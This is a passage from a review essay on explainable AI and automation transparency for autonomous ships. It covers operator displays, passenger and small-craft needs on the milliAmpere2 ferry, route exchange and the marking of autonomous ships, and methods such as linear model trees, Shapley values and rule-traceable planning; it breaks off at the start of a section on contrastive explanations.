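None of these results suggests that more disclosure is always better. Before their experiment, Van de Merwe and colleagues warned that showing everything at once would probably overload a supervisor. In slides for DNV, van de Merwe (2023) describes the goal of transparency as keeping the operator aware of the situation without overloading them.

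The time available to the operator matters most. Suppose the reasoning layer takes an extra ten seconds to read. Ten minutes into the crossing encounter, with 12.5 minutes left until the closest approach, that delay would use up little more than 1% of the remaining time. In the harder version of the Trondheim canal experiment, where participants had 20 seconds, it would use up half. The abstract of the 34-navigator study advises developers to take care when extending the principle to time-critical applications. An operator with seconds left needs to see the hazard and a workable manoeuvre, and can read the reasoning afterwards.

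The effect of complexity is harder to judge, partly because "complex" can refer to obstacles or to the number of ships. For the traffic situations they prepared, van de Merwe and colleagues called an encounter complex when obstacles restricted own ship's choice of manoeuvre, and treated the number of ships as a separate factor. Information about the software's reasoning is likely to help when obstacles restrict that choice, since it may show that the software rejected the obvious turn because of a buoy to starboard. If the experiment used the same definition, its encouraging result for complex traffic may not apply to a crowded strait.

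The full display also becomes more cluttered in crowded water, just when the operator has less time for each ship. It marks every ship with a circle, a ship type and often a label for the type of encounter, so 20 ships could produce 60 marks, some of them on top of each other. The minimum display still needs only one planned track and a few lines of text.

Workload depends on more than the amount of information displayed. Most of the 17 earlier experiments that measured workload found no increase with transparency, and some found a decrease. A supervisor who can see that the ship will turn in two minutes doesn't have to work it out from the heading and the time. But in one experiment, operators looked at the display for longer when it had more symbols, and in another, a higher workload was attributed to extra text. A short label next to the ship it concerns will probably take less attention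 than a paragraph in a side panel.

### A display that adapts to the operator

Zhang and colleagues propose that the system itself should adjust how much detail it shows. Their adaptive transparency framework uses three sets of data. System data include the operating mode, the system's confidence in the sensors, the COLREGs rule it is applying, CPA and TCPA. Environmental data cover traffic, visibility, weather and the quality of the link to shore. Operator data include response times, signs of workload, past interventions, and measures of trust and situation awareness.

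One part of the software estimates the operator's state from these data. Another, the explanation manager, selects what to show and when. The operator's response then feeds back into the next estimate, and the system keeps a record for later safety checks. The framework has five kinds of explanation, which could work in the crossing encounter as follows:

| Explanation | Possible situation | Possible display |
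|---|---|---|
| Overview | The encounter begins, with 22.5 minutes to the closest approach | Planned track and "GW" |
| Rationale | The operator opens the ship's display after ten minutes | "Crossing from starboard, 0.71 miles, limit 1 mile" |
| Uncertainty | Radar and AIS disagree about the other ship's speed | "0.71 miles at 12 knots, 0.13 at 10" |
| Alternative actions | Shallow water prevents the turn to starboard after ten minutes | "Slow to 6 knots: 1.79 miles" |
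| Emergency takeover | The planned turn hasn't happened after 18 minutes | "Turn 30° to starboard now" |

Zhang and colleagues propose the framework at the end of a literature review and report no test of it. They name its inputs and the kinds of explanation but give no rule for choosing which explanation to show. The experiments on fixed displays support the idea that the right amount of detail depends on the situation, but they don't show that software can choose that amount well.

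Estimating the operator's state may be the hardest part. A slow response could mean that the operator is overloaded or thinking carefully. In the 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, experienced operators took longer than others but reported a lower workload. A system that treated slowness as overload might hide information from experienced operators, who are best able to use it.

Changing the display also creates an ambiguity that a fixed display avoids. If a ship has no label, the software may have missed the ship, or the explanation manager may have removed the label to reduce clutter. An adaptive display would therefore need some marks that never disappear, especially the one showing that the software has detected a ship.

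A simpler option is a display that always shows detected ships and the planned track, and lets operators open the reasoning with one click when they have time. This follows the order in which van de Merwe and colleagues expect supervisors to "dig deeper", and the software doesn't have to guess the operator's mental state. However, an operator who suspects nothing may never click. A useful experiment would compare this display with a fixed one and an adaptive one, give operators several ships and some faulty plans, and measure which faults they caught in time.

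## Human-centred explanation: who needs to know what

Human-centred explainable AI starts from the needs of the people who use or encounter a system, whereas most earlier work on explainable AI focused on developers, who have to interpret a model to improve it. Layered radar displays serve people trained to read them, but a passenger on an autonomous ferry has no such training, and a kayaker in its path can't see the display. Both still need to understand something about the ferry, if only whether it has detected the kayak.

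Veitch and Alsos (2021) applied human-centred explanation to autonomous ships in *Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, a year before they published their systematic review. They argue that explanation methods made for experts do not necessarily work for passengers, remote operators or the crews of other vessels.

### A ferry that works like an elevator

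The main example is *milliAmpere2*, the electric ferry from the Trondheim takeover experiment. It crosses, docks and undocks by itself, at a spot where a man also carries passengers by rowing boat. People on board have a screen and a communication link to the remote operation centre.

Veitch and Alsos used model-based reasoning, a method from research on how scientists form new concepts. They looked through recent projects at their university, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), for examples of analogy, visualisation and mental simulation.

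A sign for passengers uses an analogy, explaining that the ferry "works like an elevator" and comes when they press a button. Someone who has used an elevator then knows how to call the ferry and that nobody needs to steer it. The sign also lists what people may bring aboard, such as pets and strollers, but leaves out sensors and route planning.

Visualisation covers anything that makes the ferry's internal state visible, such as a plot of sensor data for a developer or a display of the system's limits for an operator. Veitch and Alsos also include the ferry's shape and materials. Norwegian SciTech News' *NTNU trials world's first urban autonomous passenger ferry* reports that the designers chose wooden railings and benches for a warmer feel and expected the spacious deck to help passengers feel safe. This stretches the idea of explanation a long way, because a wooden railing gives no reason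 for anything the ferry does and would feel just as warm if the collision avoidance system were faulty.

Mental simulation means imagining how the vessel will behave. Developers can run a numerical model, and operators can practise in a virtual copy of the canal. Passengers judge the ferry partly by how its motion feels, and people on other boats watch how it moves. If the ferry slows early and smoothly for a kayak, the kayaker can predict that it will stop.

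### The audiences and their needs

The table summarises what Veitch and Alsos set out for each audience. "Deadlock" in the last two rows means that two vessels are each waiting for the other to move.

| Audience | Situation | What they need from an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Technical training; mostly office work with simulated scenarios | Visualisations of the models, live sensor data and a description of the training data |
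| Operators, safety attendants and crew | Trained mariners; urgent decisions with direct consequences | The system's current state and intention, the boundary between AI and human control, and when to intervene |
| Passengers | On board, with little or no knowledge of navigation | Confirmation that the vessel "sees" other objects and avoids them |
| Sailing boats, leisure boats and kayaks without AIS; bystanders | Varying skills; confined water; unreliable radio contact | Confirmation that the vessel "sees" them, to prevent collisions, dangerous situations and deadlocks |
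| Fishing boats, ferries and other ships with AIS | Trained mariners; often in traffic lanes; reliable radio contact | Clear information about its intentions, to prevent collisions and deadlocks and keep traffic moving |

A kayaker and a ship's officer therefore need different information from the same autonomous ship. The kayaker can often get out of the way in seconds and mainly wants to know whether that is necessary. In the crossing encounter, the officer of the westbound ship has to keep course and speed at first, so the officer needs to know whether and when the autonomous ship will turn, as well as whether it has detected the westbound ship.

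Veitch and Alsos contrast this approach with what they call technology-centred explainable AI:

| Question | Technology-centred | Human-centred |
|---|---|---|
| What is the mission? | Make the model more accurate and efficient | Establish and maintain a relationship between user and machine |
| What form do explanations take? | Data-driven visualisations of mathematical models | Mental models built on analogies |
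| What happens as machines gain autonomy? | People lose the same amount | Human autonomy can vary separately |
| Is a "black box" a problem? | Yes, it holds back development | Users can succeed without knowing its inner workings |
| What do people contribute to safety? | Errors | Resilience |
| How does it present the AI? | Often with human-like qualities, which oversells it | With its limitations, to manage expectations |
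| How can it improve human work? | Through computation | Through collaboration |

For the third row, they compare how much autonomous and human control ten vessels have. The balsa raft *Kon-Tiki*, which Thor Heyerdahl sailed across the Pacific in 1947, has no autonomous control and very little human control, since wind and current determine its course. The car ferry *Bastø Fosen VI* has a lot of both, because it can cross the Oslofjord and dock automatically but also has two deck officers and full manual controls. These examples show that autonomy is not a fixed quantity divided between people and machines.

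The comparison shows that a ship can have plenty of both human and automated control. The two still conflict at the moment of decision, because *Bastø Fosen VI* can follow only one course at a time, and either the officer or the software sets it.

The two columns also overlap more in practice than in the table. In 2021, Alsos co-wrote another paper that uses linear model trees, a computational method, to explain a docking program and adapts the display to the user. That work needs both an accurate account of the model and an understanding of the audience.

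### What a design case study can establish

*Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence* develops concepts from design cases. Its abstract presents as a finding that usability, trust and safety are the main processes of human-centred explanation. These categories sort the examples, but they can't show how much an explanation improves any of the three. A table in the paper says that visual signals enhance safety, which is best read as a description of the signals' purpose.

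Design cases help identify people whom a technical study would overlook. For example, a study that tests only how developers read a neural network will not reveal that kayakers need information too. The cases also show that certain kinds of explanation are possible, since someone has built or drawn them.

All the paper's main examples came from the university where Veitch and Alsos worked, and designers tend to notice the needs their designs meet. The paper also appeared a year before the public first rode *milliAmpere2*. Its list of passenger needs was therefore a set of hypotheses that the ferry's later trials could test.

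### The claim that users need not know the inner workings

The boldest of the seven contrasts is that people can use an AI successfully without knowing how it works inside. The rest of the paper supplies the materials for an argument, which one can set out in five steps:

1. An explanation does its job if it helps a person and a machine interact well.
2. What a person needs for this depends on what they do with the vessel or near it.
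3. People can learn to use a machine from a familiar comparison, even one that leaves out the mechanism.
4. None of the needs of passengers, operators or other vessels includes the software's internal calculations.
5. Passengers, operators and other vessels can therefore deal with the AI successfully without knowing those calculations.

Elevators are good evidence for the third step. Most riders couldn't describe an elevator's brakes or control program, but they still reach the right floor. The first step is more open to dispute because it sets the standard for judging an explanation. Zhang and colleagues write that accountability becomes difficult if users can't understand or explain automated decisions, especially when operators remain responsible in critical situations. A person might work smoothly with a system for years and still be unable to explain what it did when something went wrong.

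The fourth step depends on what counts as "inner workings". The phrase could mean only code and numerical weights, or also which sensors the system relies on, what it has detected and when it tends to fail. Which meaning is used hardly matters for a passenger but is decisive for an operator.

#### The passenger

Passengers only have to board, stay inside the railings and get off. During the ferry's first public trial in 2022, Petermann, Papachristos and Alsos (2023), in *Interaction Between Humans and Autonomous Systems*, asked 15 passengers what they wanted to know. The passengers had taken a three-minute trip on the ferry, which had two screens on its mast, and then compared two designs. The simple design had a progress bar, a picture of the ferry's state and a short description. The technical one had a map with the planned path, and also showed the speed, battery level, thruster data,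 detected objects and the system's health.

Thirteen of the 15 preferred the simple screen. The passengers also rated 15 items of information from 1 to 10 for importance:

| Item | Mean rating |
|---|---:|
| Current state (such as docked, halted or object detected) | 9.0 |
| Map with planned path and position | 8.8 |
| Continuous progress of the journey | 8.5 |
| Picture of the current state | 7.5 |
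| System health | 7.4 |
| Speed | 6.1 |
| Object detection | 5.2 |
| Thruster information | 2.6 |
| Radar view | 2.6 |
| View from the laser scanner | 1.9 |

The low ratings for thrusters, radar and laser data support the claim about inner workings. One passenger reported feeling rather unsafe when shown technical information they couldn't understand. Even people who enjoyed the technical screen thought most passengers could do without it.

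The map and the system's health, which passengers rated second and fifth, were on the technical screen, which most of them rejected. One passenger compared the simple screen's progress bar to a "loading bar" that meant little without a map. Passengers seem to have disliked the clutter more than the information, and they might have preferred a simple screen with a map to either design. Petermann and colleagues conclude that less information produces more trust than all the available information, but the passengers only chose between the two screens and did not rate their trust in each.

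The results only partly match the 2021 list of needs. Veitch and Alsos expected passengers to want confirmation that the ferry detects other objects, but object detection ranked eleventh of 15 items, just below the number of passengers on board. However, the top-rated item included a message that the ferry had detected an object, and some passengers wanted the map to show traffic so they could see why the ferry had stopped. Passengers may care about detection mainly when it interrupts the trip.

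These passengers had come out of curiosity, and a safety attendant stood ready to take control. Eight of the 15 thought they would trust an unmanned ferry less if it gave them no information. They also expected to need more information in a breakdown or an encounter with another vessel. An elevator is a poor guide to such cases because it can usually wait safely in its shaft, while a ferry stopped in a canal may be in another boat's path. In an emergency, passengers need to know whether a person has noticed the problem and how to reach that person, but they still don't need to know how the software works.

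#### The operator and the rare error

An operator must be able to catch mistakes that the software doesn't report, and routine successful trips are a poor test of this ability. Alsos, Saghafian and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry*, report that *milliAmpere2* made almost 500 trips during the 2022 trial. Even if a ferry completed 500 trips without a dangerous error, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 170 trips (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). An operator could supervise all 500 trips without discovering that their understanding of how the system detects boats was completely wrong.

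Suppose a ferry encounters 1,000 vessels, including 20 small wooden boats without AIS, and its software fails to detect one of those 20 and one of the other 980. An operator who knows only that the ferry works like an elevator has no reason to suspect one encounter more than another, and must check all 1,000 to be sure of catching either error. An operator who knows that wooden boats return weak radar echoes can watch more closely where such boats are common. Carefully checking those 20 encounters, 2% of the total, would catch half the errors.

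The useful fact here is about how the system senses its surroundings. It is much simpler than a list of network weights, but it still describes the system's inner workings, and a comparison with an elevator would not convey it.

Ships already have a precedent in radar, which an officer can use well without being able to design its signal processing. But Rule 6 of the COLREGs requires officers to take their radar's "characteristics, efficiency and limitations" into account when choosing a safe speed. They have to know that rain and waves can hide a small boat, because otherwise they would assume that an empty screen means there are no boats nearby.

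The 2021 paper lists several things operators need to know, including the system's state and intention, the boundary of its control and when to intervene. It also calls for explanations of the system's limitations. Operators can't know when to intervene without some idea of how the system fails. The claim about "inner workings" therefore holds for operators if the term means code and weights. If it also covers what the software has detected and the conditions in which its sensors fail, the paper's list of needs contradicts the claim.

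### Telling other ships what the vessel will do

Crews of other ships can't see the autonomous ship's display, so any explanation has to reach them from a distance. The simplest source is the ship's movement. *Your friendly and communicative MASS* (2021) discusses how to make that movement natural and understandable to people on conventional ships, fishing boats and leisure craft. Software may extrapolate a complex situation further into the future than a person can, so a turn based on its predictions could puzzle people nearby.

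Route exchange would show the reason for such a turn in advance. The ship sends its next waypoints over a radio data link, and the receiving ship displays them on its electronic chart. Porathe argues in *Safety of autonomous shipping* that ships could use route exchange and transmitted "intended routes" to coordinate early and avoid close encounters, and so rely less often on software to interpret COLREGs words such as "early" and "substantial".

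In the crossing encounter, the autonomous ship is heading north and plans to turn 30° to starboard after 12 minutes, which would give a passing distance of 1.45 miles. After ten minutes, the officer on the westbound ship sees no sign of a turn, concludes that the autonomous ship isn't giving way and slows from 12 knots to 6. Two minutes later the autonomous ship turns as planned. Each move is reasonable, but together they reduce the passing distance to 0.79 miles (again assuming instant changes of course and speed), because the slower westbound ship has not cleared the water into which the autonomous ship turns. If the officer had seen the planned turn on the chart, they would have had no reason to slow down.

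Song and colleagues describe a more selective version, in which ships exchange intentions only when the risk of collision exceeds a set threshold. This would reduce clutter on the chart, but some worrying encounters might not trigger an exchange. In the crossing encounter, the predicted 0.71 miles would start the exchange at once under a one-mile limit but not under a half-mile limit, although an officer might well be worried. Song and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Namgung and colleagues, which found that autonomous ships avoid collisions more safely when they exchange intentions with other vessels than when they act independently.

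An intended route helps only while it is up to date. If the software changes its plan because of a fishing boat, a chart that still shows the old route is worse than one that shows no route. Route exchange also leaves out vessels without the equipment, including most small craft in a city canal.

Two master's students at NTNU, Hodne and Skåden (2022), explored conversation with the ship as another form of transparency in *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces*. A second NTNU thesis, *Automation transparency in the maritime domain* (2022), addresses leisure boats. It presents external displays that people on nearby boats can read without special equipment, and tests them in virtual reality. The thesis concludes that such displays should show the vessel's status and intention, because people need more information about an autonomous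 vessel than about a conventional one. It calls the results promising but says real-life experiments are needed to confirm them. Participants in virtual reality don't have to read the display against low sun or from a pitching boat, and they face no physical danger if they misread it.

### Should an autonomous ship identify itself?

A ship could also reveal only that it is operating autonomously. In slides for a safety conference, Porathe (2019) listed such identification with three other measures: separate fairways or times for autonomous traffic, shared intentions, and "moving havens", reserved zones that travel with the ship along its planned route. A summary of his work, *MASS, the COLREGS, and Automation Transparency*, describes a suggestion to mark the ship with a purple light at the masthead and a letter A on its AIS symbol.

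In *Interaction Between Manned and Autonomous Ships* (2019), Porathe considers whether an autonomous ship should identify itself as autonomous or stay anonymous and behave like any other ship. He argues that it should identify itself. He also wants other seafarers to be able to check whether the ship has detected them and what it intends to do.

A mark identifying a ship as autonomous could stop officers from relying on habits that work only between people, such as settling an awkward crossing by radio or expecting the other crew to know from local custom that a ferry is about to turn for the harbour. But the mark doesn't show whether the ship has detected the officer's own vessel, which Veitch and Alsos list as the main thing people on small craft need to know.

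The objection is that people may treat a marked ship differently. Suppose the roles in the crossing encounter were reversed, so that the westbound ship is autonomous, with an "A" on her AIS symbol, and the northbound ship has a crew and must give way. The northbound ship's officer believes the software will always avoid a collision and holds course to save time. After waiting 15 minutes, the autonomous ship turns 30° to starboard, and the two pass 1.23 miles apart. The officer has broken the rules, avoided a detour and had more room than the 0.71 miles there would have been if neither ship had acted. An officer who gets away with this a few times may well try it again, perhaps with a ship whose software has missed the encounter.

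Song and colleagues report related concerns about mixed traffic, in which autonomous and conventional ships share the same water. They cite Ahvenjärvi's point that the behaviour of autonomous ships will influence that of conventional ones. They also cite a 2022 study in which Veitch and colleagues warn that autonomous ships could create additional risks by changing how seafarers on crewed ships behave. These concerns weaken the case for marking autonomous ships, but less than they may seem to. Crews can often recognise a well-known autonomous ship by its name or appearance, so leaving it unmarked may not stop them from behaving differently. Odd manoeuvres by an unmarked ship could also unsettle other crews, who would not know what caused them.

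Song and colleagues point out that a ship's level of autonomy may change during a voyage, for example from automatic navigation in open sea to close human oversight near a port. The mark would have to change with it. If a remote operator took control ten minutes into the crossing encounter and the purple light stayed on, the other officer would be preparing for the wrong kind of decision-maker.

The VR test of external displays provides evidence on whether people find such information useful, but the dispute over marking is about how they behave. To settle it, researchers would need to give officers the same encounters with marked and unmarked ships, and record how early they act and how much room they leave. Officers would probably also have to meet marked ships many times, since anyone tempted to exploit the ships' caution would first have to learn about it.

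### From ferry passengers to working officers

Researchers have learned most about passengers since 2021. The 2022 trial carried more than 1,500 people in three weeks. *Dataset on passenger acceptance during autonomous ferry public trials* (2024) contains 25 interviews and 884 pairs of questionnaires that passengers completed before and after their trip. *Questionnaire dataset about user experience of an autonomous ferry* contains 146 responses from a second trial in summer 2024. Petermann, Alsos and colleagues (2026) used 164 interviews about the first trial to write design guidelines for a ferry whose manoeuvres passengers can understand without a visible operator.

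This is far more evidence than was available for the 2021 paper, but it concerns one ferry on one short crossing, and much of it comes from the same three weeks. The 2022 dataset covers perceived safety, trustworthiness and reliability. The answers can show whether passengers accepted the ferry, but those who did may still have misunderstood what it was doing.

*From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes and colleagues, 2025) proposed a survey for officers on trust, usability and explanation. Participants would first judge a traffic situation from radar images on their own, then see the decision of a "maritime assistant" and the feature that most influenced it. The researchers hoped to learn later how preferences differ between roles, such as navigators and engineers.

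Jirak and colleagues published the results in September 2026 as *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. They recruited through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Of the 62 who stated their sea experience, 31 had more than six years.

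The assistant was a set of prepared images, each recommending the correct decision. The explanations were importance scores for two quantities, "speed" and "rudder". Participants generally found the output easy to understand but disagreed that it had changed what they intended to do. Most had already judged the situations correctly, so good advice gave them no reason to change their minds.

The survey can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, because participants saw both together. Adding up the eight ratings of the assistant doesn't help either, because a factor analysis found that they measured three different things. The researchers also reversed the scoring of the predictability item after finding that it correlated negatively with the others, so a participant who found the assistant very predictable counts as less satisfied in the combined score.

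People can also understand an explanation without getting the information they need. In the crossing encounter, the officer could easily read a high score for "rudder", but couldn't learn from it whether the software had measured the other ship's speed correctly or which rule it had applied.

The officers' written comments give a better indication of what they need to know. Several worried about faulty sensors, jamming and false satellite positions, and doubted that the assistant could handle a sequence of encounters as well as a single one. These concerns are about the system's inputs and limits, and understanding those would also help an operator catch a rare error. Participants also warned of distraction and too many alarms on the bridge, so they might not want all this information on the screen at once.

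The study doesn't break down the explanation ratings by rank, so it is unclear whether captains and students want different things. Its participants had experience of a ship's bridge, and someone supervising six ships from ashore may have other questions. Van de Merwe's display layers draw on interviews that examined the supervisor's task more directly, but with only 11 navigators, a much smaller group. To come closer to establishing what each group needs, a survey could give officers and remote operators the same encounters, leave out different pieces of information and ask what they still needed before deciding.

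## How explanations of a manoeuvre are computed

The officers in the survey by Jirak and colleagues saw importance scores for "speed" and "rudder". How software produces such an explanation depends on how it chooses manoeuvres. Some collision avoidance systems simulate many possible manoeuvres, score each with a formula that engineers wrote, and choose the one with the best score. The formula contains the reasons for the choice, so the software only has to report them. A neural network has only its weights, which don't stand for reasons, so engineers often build a second, simpler model that imitates the network and explain that model instead.

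### A tree that imitates a docking network

In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) used linear model trees to explain a neural network that docks a vessel in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good results. It receives nine numbers, including the distance to the berth, the vessel's speeds and the position of the nearest obstacle, and sets the force and angle of two stern thrusters and the force of one bow thruster. Between its inputs and outputs are two layers of 400 artificial neurons each, with 165,600 weights in total.

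The imitation is a linear model tree, which an algorithm builds in three steps:

1. The network docks from hundreds of starting points, and the researchers record every situation and what the network did in it.
2. The algorithm divides the situations in two by a threshold on one input, such as "less than 50 metres from the berth". It picks a threshold that lets simple formulas match the network closely, then divides the parts again until the tree has enough end points, or leaves.
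3. In each leaf, the algorithm fits a linear formula for every thruster setting, *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*, where the *x*'s are the inputs.

To explain an action, the software finds the leaf for the current situation and compares the terms of its formula. The importance of input *f* is

*I*<sub>f</sub> = *w*<sub>f</sub>*x*<sub>f</sub> / Σ|*w*<sub>j</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>|.

In an invented example, a leaf calculates the bow thruster's force in kilonewtons as 0.5 times the sideways distance to the berth in metres, minus 30 times the sideways speed in metres per second, plus 4. At 40 metres and 0.2 metres per second, the terms are 20, −6 and 4, so the force is 18. The explanation leaves out the constant and divides each of the other two terms by the sum of their absolute values, 26. Distance gets 77%, and speed gets −23% because it reduced the force.

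The formula does not include the route through the tree. If the tree selected this leaf because the nearest obstacle was more than 30 metres away, that distance determined which formula applied but is missing from the explanation. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that a leaf containing only a constant gives no explanation.

An explanation based on the tree is useful only if the tree behaves like the network, which researchers call fidelity. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) describes the first version of the tree, which was large and fairly inaccurate. The later study made the algorithm consider the inputs in a fixed order, first the vessel's position and heading relative to the berth, then the nearest obstacle, then the speeds. This gave smaller trees that matched the network better.

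| Tree | Leaves | Mean error, as a share of each thruster setting's range |
|---|---:|---:|
| First version | 681 | 7.6–9.3% |
| Later study, no fixed order | 467 | 3.8–7.8% |
| Later study, fixed order | 100 | 1.8–2.7% |
| Later study, fixed order | 312 | 1.3–2.2% |

The first row comes from a different set of test runs, so the comparison with the others is rough. Even the smallest tree is too large for a person to take in as a whole.

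Small average errors can still change the outcome. In one run close to the harbour's edge, the network docked, but all three trees in the later study failed when they steered in its place. In normal use the network would steer and the tree would only explain its actions, so these failures don't make the explanations wrong. But a 2% average error is a poor guide to how accurate the explanations are in tight situations, when an operator most needs them to be correct.

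Gjærum and colleagues found that the first tree differed most from the network in runs where the network failed, and they suggest using such a difference to alert a supervisor. However, a difference could also mean that the tree had too few examples of that situation.

### Explaining software from the outside

Engineers call this kind of imitation a surrogate model. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) wanted one that could explain the firm SeeByte's navigation software without altering it. The software runs small uncrewed vessels and switches between six behaviours: wait, transit, survey, hold position, replanned transit and avoid obstacle.

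The researchers recorded the vessel's behaviour at 5,056 moments in ten simulated missions, along with five facts about each moment, such as the current objective and whether the vessel had found an obstacle. They trained several models to predict the behaviour from the facts. A decision tree with at most 15 leaves was right about 90% of the time, as often as a neural network, and they chose the tree because people can read it. A template turns the prediction and its main cause into a sentence, for example that the vessel has changed its path because of an obstacle.

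In a trial with two vessels on the Charles River in Boston, accuracy rose to 99%. However, SRPE's project page, *Explainable AI and Autonomy for the Maritime Domain*, notes that the trial used only some of the objectives from the simulation. It left out holding position, one of the behaviours that the tree had confused with others, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the method works better on real water.

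To find the main cause, the researchers also tried Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025) gives the formula for a system that learned by reinforcement:

φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] · [*f*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *f*(*S*)].

Here *d* is the number of inputs, *S* runs over every set of inputs without *j*, and *f*(*S*) is the output when the model is given only the inputs in *S*. Suppose a model scores the need to turn at 10 with no inputs, 30 with only the passing distance, 20 with only the time left and 60 with both. Distance adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 30. Time adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 20. The two values add up to 50, which is the rise from 10 to 60.

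A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible sets of inputs, so software has to estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. Some sets combine input values that could never occur together, such as a ship half a mile ahead, closing at 17 knots, with 20 minutes until the closest approach. According to *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026), earlier maritime studies have used Shapley values to interpret models of accidents, ship types and the detention of ships in port. A remote operator may have only minutes to study such results, which is less time than an analyst has.

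### A clear explanation of the wrong model

Gavriilidis and colleagues give an example of a false explanation. The vessel had begun its survey, but one of the five facts did not yet reflect this, and the tree predicted the wrong behaviour. The explanation was as fluent as the correct ones. The two ways of finding the cause also disagreed. The tree had used three facts for its prediction, while the Shapley values attributed it to the current objective alone. The researchers suspect that some errors arise because the software depends on an internal state that the five facts leave out. If so, more training on the same facts would not remove those errors.

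A surrogate can also predict every recorded action correctly and still give the wrong reason. For example, a network might turn whenever a ship on a collision course comes within 3.4 miles. If the ships in all the recorded encounters close at 17 knots, 3.4 miles always means 12 minutes to the collision. A surrogate that turns at 12 minutes then matches the network in every encounter, and "turning because 12 minutes remain" sounds sensible. But when a ship closes at 8.5 knots, the network turns with 24 minutes left. An operator who believed the explanation would not expect the turn yet and might take it for a fault.

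Researchers need to check whether the surrogate still matches the network in encounters where distance and time are no longer correlated, because more tests of the same kind would not reveal the error. The docking trees were tested from new starting points but always in the same simulated harbour, so their low error rates are weak evidence of how accurate they would be in any other port.

### A separate danger score for each ship

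Engineers can instead build the network so that it produces some of the explanation itself. At Osaka Metropolitan University, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, did so for a simulated ship that learns to reach a waypoint among up to six others. Their system has two networks. The actor sets the rudder, and the critic estimates the total future reward, or *Q*, that an action will bring. An ordinary critic gives one number for the whole situation. Theirs adds up separate estimates:

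*Q* = *Q*<sub>waypoint</sub> + *Q*<sub>ship 1</sub> + *Q*<sub>ship 2</sub> + …

A low value for one ship means that the critic expects danger from it. During training, the penalties depend on how far a ship intrudes into an oval zone around own ship:

danger = 1 − √((*x*/*a*)² + (*y*/*b*)²),

where *x* is the other ship's distance to the side and *y* its distance ahead or astern. The zone extends 6.4 ship's lengths ahead and 3.2 to starboard, but only 1.6 to port and astern. The simulated ship is 340 metres long. If it were own ship in the crossing encounter and held its course, the danger would be about 0.15 when the other ship crossed one mile ahead. At the closest approach, 0.71 miles off the port bow, the other ship would already be outside the zone. Danger in this model therefore doesn't simply follow the closest point of approach that officers use.

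An estimate of each ship's danger doesn't show which ship the software is avoiding. Yoshioka and Hashimoto tried two measures of the software's "intention". One compares the critic's estimates for the chosen rudder angle with those for going straight, and attributes the turn to whichever estimates improve. The other uses attention values, which are weights inside the actor that show how strongly each ship influences the rudder. These weights add up to 1, so a harmless ship gets nearly all the attention when no other ship matters. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore multiplied each ship's attention value by its danger estimate.

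In the same simulated encounter, the two measures show a similar trend about 600 seconds in but differ between 200 and 500 seconds. Nothing in the experiment shows which is right. The method has since changed. According to Osaka Metropolitan University's release on the 2025 journal version, it now multiplies attention by the *change* in danger that the action causes. This is an improvement, because a ship can be dangerous without being the reason for a turn. A poster by Yoshioka still lists assessment by qualified mariners as future work.

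The danger scores are also an indirect explanation of the manoeuvre, because the critic produces them but the actor steers, and the actor may not have learned the critic's estimates perfectly. The rewards contain no term for the COLREGs, so the system can indicate which ship it is avoiding but not which rule requires the manoeuvre.

### Tracing a decision to a rule

Software can name the rule behind a manoeuvre only if the rule is in a form it can check. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses checkable versions of the give-way rules for crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters. The encounter must last for a minimum time before the duty applies, and the vessel must then make a detectable course change. For a crossing encounter, a trace of these checks could read: "Other ship to starboard, risk of collision, condition has lasted one minute: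 crossing, Rule 15, give way." An officer can check each part against the radar. The trace explains why own ship has to turn, but not why the software chose a turn of 30° rather than 20°.

When three ships are involved, the trace may contain a contradiction because the COLREGs define duties between pairs of ships. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a vessel that must keep her course and speed for a ship overtaking her and, at the same time, turn to starboard for a ship crossing her path. The rules put avoiding a collision first but don't specify which of the two duties takes priority.

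Lercher and colleagues rank the requirements only as far as the law does. One manoeuvre is at least as good as another if, for every requirement it meets less well, it better meets a more important one. If holding course would cause a collision with the crossing ship, turning is better, even though it breaks the duty to the overtaking ship. If both manoeuvres avoid collisions and each breaks one duty, neither ranks above the other.

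This makes it possible to audit each breach afterwards. In seven encounters with two to four vessels, Lercher and colleagues could show for every rule breach that a requirement of higher or unranked priority had forced it, or that no available manoeuvre would have satisfied the rule. They argue that a planner that adds up weighted costs is harder to audit, because changing a single weight can alter its behaviour unpredictably.

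### Why this manoeuvre and not another

Many planners add up the costs of a manoeuvre, and Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) show in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* how to derive a short explanation from the sum. They build on a finding from the social sciences that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else. An answer then needs to give only the difference between the two, which is much shorter than a full list of causes. Jose and colleagues call this a contrastive explanation, in which the proposed manoeuvre is the "fact" and the one it is compared with is the "foil".

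The planner simulates a set of candidate manoeuvres, each a fixed change of course and speed. It gives each candidate seven penalty scores and selects the one with the lowest total. The scores cover the risk of collision, compliance with the COLREGs, switching from one type of manoeuvre to another, departures from the planned course and speed, and changes from the previous course and speed. The planner repeats the calculation after five seconds.

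The explanation takes four steps:

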